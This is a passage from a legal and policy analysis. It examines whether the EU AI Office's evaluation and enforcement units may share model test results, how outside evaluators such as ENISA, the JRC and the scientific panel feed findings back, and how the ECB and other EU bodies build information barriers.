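The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It allows the Office to use information it collects while supervising AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Both A2 and A3 work for that purpose, so this limit does not stop them from sharing the information with each other.

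A recital in the same law goes further, but only for information passing between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, both of which the Commission enforces. Information obtained under one should be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A recital is not binding on its own, and this one also allows the officials enforcing the Digital Services Act to ask the AI Office for its opinion on a risk assessment. Still, it is the closest the legislation comes to an information barrier inside the Commission. The legislators could have drawn a similar line between evaluation and enforcement under the AI Act, but they left Articles 78, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged.

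### The decision that created the Office

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) also contains no rule against passing information between the units. Like the Commission's list of the Office's tasks, it treats evaluations as a way to investigate possible infringements, alongside collecting complaints and helping to prepare Commission decisions.

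The decision does not mention A2 or A3, but it lists some evaluation work, such as developing benchmarks and monitoring unforeseen risks, separately from investigations. A later reform could build on that distinction. The Office is to operate "in accordance with Commission internal processes", and any rule on passing documents between the units would most likely be in those processes.

### Staff duties and the need to know

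Article 17 of the EU Staff Regulations bars officials from any "unauthorised disclosure" of information they receive in the line of duty, unless it is already public. The same duty applies by analogy to temporary and contract staff, who make up part of the Office. Giving such information to a journalist without permission would clearly breach it. Staff can still tell a colleague in A2 about a possible infringement, because the Office exists partly to investigate infringements and nobody has publicly forbidden such conversations.

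The Staff Regulations prohibit unauthorised disclosure, so their effect depends on what the Office's management authorises. If management instructed A3 to release test results only through a named official, an engineer who bypassed that official would be making an unauthorised disclosure and could face disciplinary action. The Staff Regulations do not create an information barrier, but they would give legal force to one set up by management, without any change to the AI Act.

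The Commission's internal security rules come closest to limiting what colleagues can tell each other. Under its two security decisions of 2015, staff may share sensitive information, especially classified information, only with people who need it for their work. Staff can mark a document as sensitive and attach handling instructions. Access to documents at the higher levels of classification also requires a security clearance.

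This need-to-know test could keep A3's results from an A2 official who is merely curious, but it would not keep them from an A2 lawyer assigned to the company's case, who needs to know whether the company's documentation was incomplete. Most members of the mixed case teams in the 2026 recruitment notice would probably pass the test for most documents.

Security rules could still stop A3 from sharing some findings with A2. Suppose A3 found that a model gives effective help with building a biological weapon, and the Commission classified the details. An A2 lawyer without clearance could not read them. The restriction would be meant to protect the public, not to shield the company from enforcement, and the Commission could overcome it by assigning a cleared lawyer.

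### Why the Act needs some results to move

A complete ban on communication would conflict with the Act. Evaluating compliance would have little point if the result could never reach the officials who decide what to do about a breach. A3 could perhaps assess compliance itself and send A2 only a conclusion, but A2 would still need reasons it could give the company.

Article 93 is stricter, because a request to reduce a systemic risk must be based on an evaluation. The European Commission's consolidated text also requires the resulting concern to be "substantiated", which suggests that a bare warning from A3 is not enough. Whoever prepares the request needs at least a summary of what the tests found and how reliable the tests were.

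The time limit for fines also links evaluation to enforcement. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a request for information restarts the time limit, and so does a request for access to a model, whether the evaluation concerns compliance or systemic risk. A request that A3 makes only to understand a risk may therefore give A2 more time to bring a case.

These provisions require certain conclusions, with their reasons, to reach the decision-maker at certain points, but they do not require A2 to see everything. A3 could keep raw logs, early hypotheses and informal remarks by a provider's engineers to itself without making any of the articles unworkable. The Act therefore allows an information barrier between the two units, with a rule on which findings may pass and when.

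### The duty to examine every relevant fact

The most serious legal obstacle to a barrier comes from general EU law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have the EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. The Court of Justice had already developed a related duty in 1991, in *Technische Universität München* (Case C-269/90).

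The case concerned a German university that had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The exemption was available only if no equivalent instrument was made in the Community. The Commission, relying on a group of experts, decided that an equivalent was made there. The Court declared that decision invalid, partly because the experts lacked the necessary knowledge of the scientific fields concerned. It held that an institution with discretion over a complex technical matter must examine "carefully and impartially" all the relevant aspects of the individual case.

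A decision to fine an AI company would be at least as technical as the one in the microscope case, where the Court objected that the decision-makers lacked expertise. If A2 prepared the decision without access to A3's results, the company could argue that the Commission had not consulted the people who understood the model. A barrier between the units could therefore produce the same defect even though the office employs the right experts.

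The objection is strongest when A3 holds evidence that favours the company. Suppose A2 accuses the company of having weak cyber safeguards, while A3 has an unpublished test in which the safeguards worked. If the test never enters the case file, the company's outside advisers will not see it, because they only have a right of access to what is on the file. A court could overturn a fine imposed this way. The company has no reason to complain when the barrier holds back evidence against it.

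A firm that builds on another company's model can lodge a complaint, and the Commission must let the firm give its views before closing any proceedings the complaint started. The firm could argue that the Commission closed the case without examining the information A3 had.

The duty is probably weaker before a case begins. Under the implementing regulation the Commission "may" open proceedings, and Article 93 also lets it choose whether to request measures. A barrier that delays the first contact between evaluators and enforcers is therefore easier to defend than one that stays in place after the Commission has made an accusation.

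### Whether A3's knowledge is the Commission's knowledge

These objections depend on whether the Commission "knows" something that only one of its engineers knows. The Act suggests that it does, because it defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The commissioners are also collectively responsible for the Commission's decisions, even when they delegate the signature.

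Treating A3's knowledge as the Commission's is also fairer to providers. A company submits its documents to the Commission and cannot choose which unit reads them. If A3's knowledge did not count, A2 could accuse the company of withholding a report that A3 had received months before. The Commission could also avoid awkward facts by leaving them with a unit that takes no part in the decision.

There are good arguments on the other side. The Commission has tens of thousands of staff, and no decision could stand if its validity depended on everything that any of them knew. EU law also accepts that an institution may have to ignore information available to it, as with the Court's limits on the purposes for which information may be used and the protection of a company's correspondence with its independent lawyers. The duty in the microscope case concerns the relevant aspects of an individual case,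 which need not include every test an engineer has run on a model.

A court would probably treat the Commission as knowing the contents of a completed evaluation report on the model at issue, whichever unit had it. It would be less likely to treat the Commission as knowing about a suspicion that an engineer never recorded. In cases between these two, a court would be more likely to accept a barrier with a published purpose and a way to release relevant evidence than one that only kept A2 uninformed.

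The time limit for a fine depends on when the company acted, so nobody has to establish when the Commission found out. One drawback of any barrier between the units is that this period can run down while A3 knows of a breach and A2 does not.

The Office's director supervises both A2 and A3, so a barrier between the units would not stop her from learning what each knows. Any instruction would have to specify whether she may use A3's findings when she decides on a case that A2 has prepared. Otherwise, information could still pass between the units through her.

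### No barrier in the published documents

The Act, its 2026 amendments, the implementing regulation, the founding decision and the recruitment notice contain no rule that separates A2 from A3. Virkkunen's reported replies to the European Parliament concern staff numbers and the date from which information requests would be binding, so they do not answer the question either. The Office may still have a barrier, because the Commission does not have to publish an instruction about shared folders or the membership of a case team.

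The published rules allow the engineer in the example to tell A2 about the missing safety test, as long as her colleague there needs the information for work. She may even be expected to, since investigating infringements is one of the Office's tasks. A provider should therefore assume that A2 can learn what it tells A3.

### Which changes need which instrument

The Commission could introduce a good deal of separation without new legislation. Article 88 of the Act requires it to entrust the supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office but preserves the Commission's power to organise its own services. The Office's management could therefore restrict access to test data, keep some evaluators off case teams and appoint one official to decide what information A2 receives. To create a separate reporting line, the Commission could amend its January 2024 decision, which anticipates a revision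 once the Act has passed.

Providers might not trust an instruction that the Commission can withdraw at any time, but publishing it would help. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 competition case, the Court held that an institution that publishes rules limiting its own discretion cannot depart from them without good reason. A company could therefore rely on the published instruction in court, which it could hardly do with an unpublished one.

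An implementing act would be harder to reverse, because a committee of member-state representatives must vote on it. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt implementing acts that set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards in cases that may lead to a fine. This power probably covers a standard form for evaluation reports, a list of who may receive the reports, and conditions for adding them to a case file.

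It is less clear whether these powers also cover a ban on using A3's results to impose a fine. The Commission has already used them to set a five-year limit on its own ability to fine, so it evidently thinks procedural safeguards can restrict enforcement. But within that time limit, it can still act on any kind of evidence. A permanent ban on using results from systemic-risk evaluations would remove part of what the Act permits, so the Parliament and the Council would most likely need to amend the Act.

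| Change | Instrument | Main legal constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted folders, document markings and separate case teams | Internal instruction | Evidence relevant to an open case must still reach the decision-maker |
| A separate reporting line for evaluators within the Commission | Commission decision amending that of January 2024 | The evaluators' findings may still count as known to the Commission |
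| A standard evaluation report, named recipients and conditions for entering the case file | Implementing act | Compliance evaluations and requests for measures must remain possible |
| A ban on using systemic-risk results to impose fines | Probably an amendment to the Act | The ban must not withhold evidence that favours the provider |
| Removal of compliance as a ground for evaluation | Amendment to the Act | The Commission would need other ways to verify a provider's answers |
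| A separate evaluation body with its own legal powers | Amendment to the Act, probably with a founding law for the body | The law would have to state which findings the body sends to the Commission |

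## Evaluation outside the AI Office and how its results return

Besides A3, three bodies test AI models for the EU or are preparing to: an EU agency in Greece, the Commission's research service and a consortium of contractors. A panel of 60 scientists can also warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. A provider might speak more freely to these evaluators than to A3 if it believed they were further from the officials who prepare fines. Some of them are further away, but others are as close to those officials as A3 is.

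### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps EU institutions, member states and companies defend themselves against cyberattacks. Unlike the AI Office, it is a separate legal entity. The AI Act gives it no power to demand a model from a provider, so it needs the provider's consent to get one.

Anthropic first presented Mythos in April 2026. The model is so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to vetted institutions, which could fix the flaws in their software before attackers exploited them. Commission officials met the company in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join the programme, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)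 reported on 1 June.

ENISA then waited more than three months. The two sides disagreed over the type and scope of its access, and the White House complicated matters by restricting foreign use of the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, but said the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

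The date on which ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is less exact. Regnier said on the same day that ENISA already had Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*. Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* dates this to about a week after the model's launch. OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September, so ENISA had probably had it for a few days at most when Regnier spoke.

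Article 55 of the AI Act lists what providers of models with systemic risk must do, such as testing their models and reducing the risks. Punto Informatico is mistaken in describing it as a power for regulators to examine models directly, and in presenting ENISA's access to Mythos as one of its first applications. The power to demand access is the Commission's, under Article 92. Regnier cited no article and attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Anthropic had made its offer two months before the Commission could compel anyone, and the exclusion of Mythos 5.1 looks negotiated.

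The access was therefore voluntary, although Anthropic knew that the Commission might soon require it. In the spring Regnier had said that the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once the Office's enforcement powers began in August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes him and also shows that a provider can give a model directly to the Commission, without going through ENISA.

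CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning an American company for access, and called for the AI Office to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house. Since August, the Commission has no longer had to ask permission. Whether it can do the testing itself depends on A3's staff and on whom it hires.

### What ENISA may tell the AI Office

The terms of ENISA's access are not public. During the talks, TNW guessed that the sticking points included limits on sharing findings with member states, but acknowledged that nobody had disclosed what the sticking points were. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the parties were also discussing how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used its model. Neither account mentions a limit on sharing findings with the AI Office.

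Some restriction on sharing results is still plausible, because a test of Mythos may reveal unpatched flaws in other companies' software, and Anthropic would have good reason to keep those details within a small group. A complete ban on telling the AI Office is much less likely, because the Commission conducted the talks and would have had to agree to keep its own enforcers uninformed.

The AI Act does not require ENISA to send its test results to the Office, which leaves the agency a good deal of choice. ENISA's founding regulation, the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, forbids it to pass information to third parties if someone has made a reasoned request for confidential treatment. Anthropic could make such a request. The Commission may well count as a third party because it is a separate legal entity, though ENISA could argue otherwise because it was set up partly to assist the Commission.

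In practice, ENISA and DG CONNECT are close. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that ENISA supports DG CONNECT, including its cybersecurity unit. A finding that reaches that unit is inside the same department as A2 and A3, and the rules on sharing within the Commission apply.

Evaluation results could also reach the AI Office through the provider. The code of practice requires providers of models with systemic risk to send the AI Office any available external evaluation reports along with their own report on the model, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If ENISA gave Anthropic, which has signed the code, a written assessment of the dangers of Mythos 5, the company might have to forward it. The requirement would probably not cover a report on how well the model repairs a hospital's software.

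The same commitment applies to private evaluators whom a provider chooses and pays. They have no legal tie to the Commission, but the Office routinely receives their reports.

### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, tests open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run and study them. Commission spokesman Maciej Berestecki confirmed that these include Chinese models, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Politico report. The Chinese models are part of a wider scientific comparison of the capabilities, performance, limitations and risks of models from China, the United States and Europe.

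Berestecki said that the JRC had not negotiated special access or licences with the Chinese developers, and that it runs the models on its own secure infrastructure. The developers therefore had no opportunity to attach a condition about the AI Office, and they cannot watch the tests or withdraw the model partway through.

This also weakens a provider's argument about the purpose of an evaluation. The limits in *Dow Benelux* concern information that the Commission obtains through its investigative powers. A JRC researcher who downloads a published model uses no such power, so a provider would struggle to show that the Commission must confine the results to research.

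The JRC, like DG CONNECT, is a department of the Commission. It has its own management and a scientific purpose, but its researchers can send results to A2 or A3 without the information leaving the Commission. No published rule requires them to do so. The main limit on this channel is the range of models the JRC can examine. Anthropic, for example, does not publish the weights of Mythos, so the JRC cannot examine them without the company's agreement or a Commission decision.

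### The platform that ENISA and the JRC are building

The Commission's July 2026 action plan asks ENISA and the JRC to develop a secure testing platform by the end of the year. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure would use it to learn how well AI performs in security work, such as finding flaws or responding to an attack. Some tests would take place in "cyber ranges", which simulate networks so that the tests cannot damage real ones.

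The participants bring their own access keys, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their testing methods. They follow shared rules on security and confidentiality. ENISA, in coordination with the JRC, controls who may use the platform and combines the results. Companies that contribute a cyber range may receive aggregated information in return.

The plan expressly separates this work from the AI Act. The European Commission says a platform test examines whether a model suits a particular security task, while a compliance evaluation assesses the model's risks and the provider's safeguards. It adds that the two require different skills and resources, and that the platform is not intended for compliance evaluations.

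This limits what people test but not what happens to the results. The same ability can make a model useful to a defender and dangerous in an attacker's hands, so a test of its defensive value will often provide information about its potential for misuse. The action plan does not prevent ENISA from sending such a result to the AI Office, and as a policy document it could not bind either body as legislation does.

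The shared confidentiality rules may settle whether participants can report what they find, but that will be difficult because participants use separate access keys and each may have accepted different terms from the provider. Two participants could make the same discovery about the same model, and only one might be free to report it.

The action plan also announces a separate EU evaluation capacity for 2027, which would assess systemic risks and support the AI Office's regulatory work.

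### The Capgemini consortium

The AI Office also buys evaluation work from a consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. Capgemini leads the consortium and, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, will model emerging cyber risks, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out technical assessments on demand.

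All three members are legally separate from the Commission, but that does little to separate their findings from enforcement. They work for the AI Office, and Capgemini describes effective enforcement of the Act as one of the aims. The Office receives the assessments it orders, and its management can pass them to A2. The consortium may be closer to enforcement than A3's task description suggests, because it helps design the methods for judging compliance as well as the tests.

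It is unclear how the consortium will get access to the models. For some assessments it could use a model as an ordinary paying customer. Deeper access would need the provider's consent or a formal evaluation, for which the Commission would have to appoint the consortium's people as independent experts and check their ties to providers. Those checks could matter because Capgemini and Wavestone are commercial firms that may also work with AI companies.

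The contract cannot require companies to have advanced models audited before deploying them in the EU, though ITPro suggests that the project could lead to such a requirement. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model but does not require the Commission's approval before release.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel has 60 members, the maximum allowed, according to LatticeFlow AI's *The US and EU Agree*. It advises the AI Office and national authorities, and can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

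The panel's independence has a firmer legal basis than that of any other evaluator the Commission appoints. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, members serve for two years in a personal capacity. During that time they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations of interest are public, which the rules do not require for outside experts in formal evaluations.

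Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. A majority of the panel must then approve it, at least 31 people if all 60 seats are filled, so one scientist with an alarming result cannot send an alert alone. The regulation justifies this threshold by the consequences an alert may have for a provider.

The panel submits the alert and its evidence through a secure interface. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert. It can ask the panel for more information first, and the two weeks do not begin until the panel answers.

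If the Office acts, the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the JRC run together, appoints a rapporteur and two other panel members to advise the Commission on the measures. The same scientists could therefore raise an alert and help shape the response. This is consistent with the regulation's first recital, which lists support for enforcement as one of the panel's purposes.

The panel has no right of its own to a provider's model or documents. If it needs documents for one of its tasks, a third of the members must authorise the rapporteur to ask the AI Office. The Office then assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may prepare an Article 91 request for the Commission to send.

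The provider's reply goes to the Commission first. On the scientific panel, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see it, for a limited time, and the rapporteur must declare that they will use it solely for the stated purpose. The Commission, which wrote these limits, placed no matching limit on its own enforcers, who hold the same documents.

Suppose the rapporteur asks for test records to advise on evaluation methods and finds signs that the model can help with cyberattacks. The declaration might prevent the panel from using those records in an alert, but A3 or A2 could still read them and act. If the panel instead asked for documents to prepare an alert, most members voting on the alert would have to rely on the three colleagues who had seen them.

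When the Commission appoints a panel member to carry out a formal evaluation, it must consider whether this could compromise the member's impartiality in a task for the panel. If so, the member must give up the panel task. There is no equivalent published rule for an A3 engineer who joins a case team.

### Joint tests with other countries' institutes

The AI Office also belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members test models together to improve their methods. The network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025, after earlier ones in San Francisco and Paris. The third exercise covered agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with tools. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity.

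The Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Unit A3 most likely did the work, given its task. The Commission did not name the models in its announcement or explain how the members obtained them.

These particular results could hardly support a fine. The Office announced them on 17 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, and the exercise was meant to improve test methods as much as to measure models. In a case, A3 could still use the results to design a more reliable evaluation. A provider could also cite them to challenge an evaluation by A3, because the members found that small changes in the design of a test can significantly affect its result.

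A similar exercise today could produce evidence for a case, because the Office's own staff would run the tests and no published rule would keep their results from A2. Results from a partner institute might not be available for enforcement. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos with Anthropic's agreement. It could refuse to share its findings, or share them only on condition that the AI Office did not use them for enforcement. The British side or the provider would set that condition.

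### How separate each channel is

| Channel | Source and terms of access | Route to the AI Office | Separation from the Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Providers' consent, on unpublished terms | Support for DG CONNECT, or a report forwarded by the provider | In law |
| Scientific panel | Providers' documents, obtained through the AI Office for a stated purpose | An alert approved by a majority | In law until the panel sends an alert |
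| Joint Research Centre | Published weights, without special agreements for the Chinese models | Ordinary contact within the Commission | In practice only |
| ENISA–JRC platform | Participants' own keys, under shared confidentiality rules | Not specified; ENISA combines the outcomes | In law for ENISA, in practice for the JRC |
| Capgemini consortium | Unclear | Work delivered under contract | None |
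| Joint testing | Not published for the July 2025 exercise | The Office's own staff produce the results | None for its own results |

Of the bodies discussed here, only ENISA can test a provider's closed model and then make a legally separate decision about whether to tell the Office. This independence gives a provider only limited protection, because ENISA is free to share its results with the Office unless the access terms or a confidentiality request prevent it.

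The origin of a result matters most to the Commission when it wants a provider to reduce a systemic risk. An ENISA test, a JRC comparison or a joint exercise does not count as the formal evaluation that Article 93 requires. Such a result can lead the Office to ask questions or open its own evaluation. The Commission would then have to confirm the risk through A3 or experts it has appointed before it could request that the provider reduce it.

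## How other EU bodies keep such functions apart

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area and also supervises the area's largest banks (113 banking groups at the start of 2025). Since 2014, a published decision has governed what information its interest-rate staff and bank supervisors may share with each other, and who must approve it. This is the closest EU precedent for an information barrier inside one institution. The EU also separates the people who establish facts from those who act on them in air accident investigation, food safety and the supervision of online platforms, but by other means.

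### Why the ECB separates its two functions

Monetary policy aims to keep prices stable, while supervision aims to keep banks safe, and these aims can conflict. If the people who set interest rates knew that several large banks would struggle with higher rates, they might hesitate to raise them even when that was needed to control inflation. Supervisors might be lenient with a bank because its failure would complicate monetary policy.

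The EU regulation that gave the European Central Bank (ECB) its supervisory tasks in 2013 bars these tasks from interfering with monetary policy or being determined by it. The rule is in Article 25 of Regulation 1024/2013, reproduced in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume I* (2026).

The ECB's barrier between supervision and monetary policy does not address the AI Office's problem, because the ECB's supervisory function both examines banks and penalises them. Penalties on banks brought in €28.5 million in 2025. Article 25 does not assure a bank that a weakness it admits to its supervisor will stay out of a penalty case.

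The ECB has a smaller division within supervision that more closely resembles the split between A3 and A2. When it suspects a breach that could lead to a penalty, it refers the matter to an internal investigating unit. The unit's officers work independently of the Supervisory Board, which runs bank supervision, and must not have helped supervise the bank in the previous two years. They can still consult the documents that the supervisors gathered.

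### Separate staff under one management

Article 25 of the Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation requires the ECB to keep its supervisory staff organisationally separate from other staff, with separate reporting lines. Decision ECB/2014/39 sets out the details (EUR-Lex, 2014).

Under Article 3 of the decision, supervisory staff report to the Chair and Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board on the substance of their work. They report to the Executive Board, which manages the whole ECB, on organisation, personnel and administration.

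The separation is incomplete at the top, because the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board must also be a member of the Executive Board. The decision also sets no waiting period for employees who move from one function to the other. They remain bound by professional secrecy but still know what they read in banks' files.

### What may pass, and on what conditions

The barrier applies in both directions. Each function classifies the information it owns, except raw data, which the ECB classifies separately. A function requesting confidential information from the other must show a need to know, and the owner normally decides whether to grant access.

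The ECB's "need to know" test is fairly generous, covering access "necessary for the fulfilment of a statutory function or task of the ECB". For documents marked confidential, it must be broad enough for staff to take over a colleague's work with minimal delay. Documents marked secret are subject to a stricter test, and a senior manager from the originating department, or someone higher, must approve access.

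Article 6 sets different conditions for different kinds of information. Much of the data comes from the standard returns in which banks report their capital and finances.

| Information | Conditions for passing it to the other function |
|---|---|
| Aggregated information that identifies no bank and reveals no policy decision in preparation | A request and a need to know; the owner may then disclose it |
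| Banks' standard returns with the names removed, from supervision to monetary policy | A request and a need to know; the owner must then disclose them |
| Returns that identify the bank, and other raw data | A request, a need to know and the Executive Board's approval |
| Assessments and policy recommendations | Prohibited, except on request, with a need to know and the Executive Board's express authorisation |

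The strictest condition applies to opinions. A monetary policy economist can obtain a named bank's figures more easily than a supervisor's view that the bank is in trouble, because the barrier is meant to stop one function's judgement from influencing the other's. Article 6 also requires the function that receives confidential information to analyse it independently, in line with its own objective, and to base any later decision solely on that analysis.

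The ECB's system of requests and approvals could suit an evaluator and an enforcer, but they would need nearly the opposite ranking of which information is most sensitive. The two ECB functions make different decisions, so each can do its work without the other's conclusions. An enforcer who wants to act on a dangerous test result needs the evaluator's conclusion and the reasons for it, and may have little use for the raw data.

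The need for a request is a further weakness. Under Article 6, a supervisor cannot volunteer an assessment to the monetary policy side except in an emergency, however important she thinks it is. Monetary policy staff have to ask for it, and they may not know that it exists. The requirement is tolerable when each side already knows roughly what the other holds, as with regular bank returns. It would work badly for an unexpected finding, which is often the most valuable result of a safety test.

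### The Executive Board as referee

If the two functions disagree about access, the Executive Board decides, and Article 5 requires it to respect the principle of separation. The ECB must also make consistent decisions on access and keep adequate records of them. An auditor could then check who received what and on whose authority, even if the exchange remained confidential.

The Executive Board manages both functions and helps to make monetary policy, so it is not neutral between them. But it has an overview of what each needs, and it can settle a dispute without a court or another institution. The ECB gave the Board this role itself, because Article 25 leaves the rules on exchanging information to the ECB.

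In practice, the approvals seem to be less individual than the text suggests. According to the *ECB Annual Report on supervisory activities 2025*, the two functions exchanged identifiable bank data, other raw data and assessments under a framework that the Executive Board had approved and reviews periodically. This appears to be standing permission for recurring exchanges, which saves time but makes how strict the separation is in practice depend more on an internal framework than on the wording of Article 6.

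### The emergency rule

In an emergency, Article 8 reverses the normal rule and requires each function to pass on confidential information without delay if the other needs it for its tasks in that emergency. Nobody has to request the information, and the Executive Board does not have to approve each exchange.

The decision takes its definition of an emergency from Article 114 of the EU's 2013 banking directive, which broadly covers adverse developments that could endanger market liquidity and the stability of the financial system. Because the definition comes from legislation, the ECB cannot widen it by changing its own rules, though it still has to judge whether a particular situation qualifies.

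The ECB used the rule in 2025, citing heightened geopolitical tensions to allow a time-limited exchange between the two functions. This suggests that the ECB interprets "emergency" to include a period of tension as well as the sudden collapse of a bank. A provider dealing with a similar barrier would want to know how broadly the institution could interpret such an exception and who decides when it ends.

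### Who decides about a bank

Separating the final decisions was harder. The EU treaties recognise only two decision-making bodies at the ECB: the Executive Board and the Governing Council, which also includes the governors of the euro area's national central banks. An ordinary regulation could not transfer either body's authority to a new supervisory body.

The legislators worked around this in Article 26. The Supervisory Board prepares a complete draft decision, and the Governing Council is deemed to have adopted it unless it objects within a set period of at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. An objection must be in writing and give reasons, in particular any monetary policy concerns, so there is at least a record if those concerns change a supervisory decision.

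Several rules protect the Supervisory Board's independence. The Council of the EU appoints its Chair for a single five-year term, after the European Parliament approves the candidate, and the Chair may not sit on the Governing Council. Only the Council of the EU can remove the Chair, on a proposal from the ECB that Parliament has approved. The Governing Council appoints four ECB representatives to the board, who may not have duties directly related to monetary policy. The remaining members come from national supervisors.

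The European Central Bank's Governing Council handles both banking supervision and monetary policy, in separate meetings with separate agendas. The same people can therefore discuss a bank's weakness in one meeting and interest rates in another. This separates the formal reasons for each decision, but governors can still remember in one meeting what they learned in the other.

If the Governing Council objects to a draft and the national supervisors concerned disagree about the objection, a mediation panel resolves the dispute. The panel has one member per participating country and decides by simple majority. By 2017 the Governing Council had not objected to any draft, so the panel had had no disputes to resolve. The European Central Bank reports that separation at this level raised no concerns in 2025 and that the panel did not have to intervene.

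This record is weaker evidence of success than it looks. In 2025 the ECB's Governing Council adopted 1,154 supervisory decisions by not objecting to them, more than four per working day. Department heads made another 1,395 under delegated powers. The lack of objections may mean that monetary policy rarely interferes with supervision, but it may also mean that the Governing Council has little time to examine most drafts.

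### Lawyers and auditors who serve both sides

The clearest exception to the separation is for support departments. Article 3 allows the ECB to share services such as information technology, personnel, internal audit and legal advice between both functions, to avoid paying for them twice. It also exempts these services' exchanges with either function from Article 6.

A lawyer may have much more influence on a decision about a bank than an IT technician does. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors raised concerns about conflicts of interest in the ECB's legal service. Several national supervisors shared these concerns, and one said it would prefer a separate legal department for supervision even at a higher cost.

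The ECB had a division for supervisory law, which reported to the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board. But other legal divisions, which reported to a member of the Executive Board, had also handled some questions about supervision. The Commission had seen no evidence of an actual conflict by 2017, so the criticism concerned only the structure.

The ECB was still adjusting its shared services in 2025, when it reorganised internal audit to strengthen the separation between supervisory and other tasks, which increased costs. It has chosen not to duplicate its support departments, even though it spent €689.8 million on supervision that year. Shared services accounted for €264.6 million of that amount, or about 38%.

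### Published rules and outside review

Article 25 requires the ECB to adopt and publish the internal rules needed to keep its tasks separate, including rules on exchanging information, and to report to the European Parliament and the Council on its compliance. The ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume II* (2026) still lists the 2014 decision as the act on the separation of tasks, so the arrangement has lasted twelve years.

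Much of the evidence that the ECB's separation works comes from the ECB's own reports. These can show that procedures exist and that the ECB used the emergency rule. They are less reliable on whether people respect the separation in informal conversation, because people who break the rules that way don't file a request that could be counted.

Banks can also challenge decisions within the ECB. The Administrative Board of Review consists of five experts who may not be current ECB staff. They take no instructions and publish their interests. The board checks whether a decision complies with the 2013 regulation. Its opinion is not binding, but the Supervisory Board must take it into account and submit a new draft decision to the Governing Council.

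The review board completed 44 opinions from 2014 to 2025. It proposed keeping the decision's content in 24 cases, proposed some change in 12 and found the other eight requests inadmissible. All five opinions in 2025 supported the original decision, and three of them concerned sanctions and enforcement. The review board does not police the information barrier, but its record suggests that people inside an institution can review its decisions independently enough to disagree fairly often.

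### Accident investigators, food scientists and platform analysts

EU law on air accidents, Regulation 996/2010, deals more directly with the fear of punishment. It makes investigators independent of aviation regulators and prosecutors and protects sensitive investigation records. Releasing such a record for another purpose requires weighing the benefit of disclosure against the harm. As an exception for the gravest cases, investigators must report suspected unlawful interference, such as sabotage. A provider worried about being frank with A3 would probably find this model the most attractive of the four.

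Under EU food safety law (Regulation 178/2002), the European Food Safety Authority assesses a risk and the Commission decides what to do about it. The authority works independently, but it publishes its scientific opinion and passes the full conclusion to the Commission. This separation protects the science from political pressure, while companies still face the consequences of an unfavourable finding.

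Of the four bodies, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency is the closest to the AI Office's institutional setting. It belongs to the Commission's Joint Research Centre and supplies technical analysis to the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. Its analysts are separate from those officials, but the two groups share information openly. The Commission therefore already has a model in which technical staff work outside an enforcement team but directly support its work.

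| Arrangement | Separation of staff | Separation of data | Separation of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Separate reporting lines under one Executive Board, with shared support services | Strong on paper: requests, a need to know and approval for sensitive material | Partial: the Supervisory Board drafts, and the Governing Council can object |
| Air accident investigation | Strong: independent investigators | Strong for sensitive records, subject to a balancing test and a duty to report suspected unlawful interference | Strong: investigators do not decide on punishment |
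| European Food Safety Authority | Strong: a separate authority | Little: the authority publishes its opinion | Strong: the authority assesses and the Commission decides |
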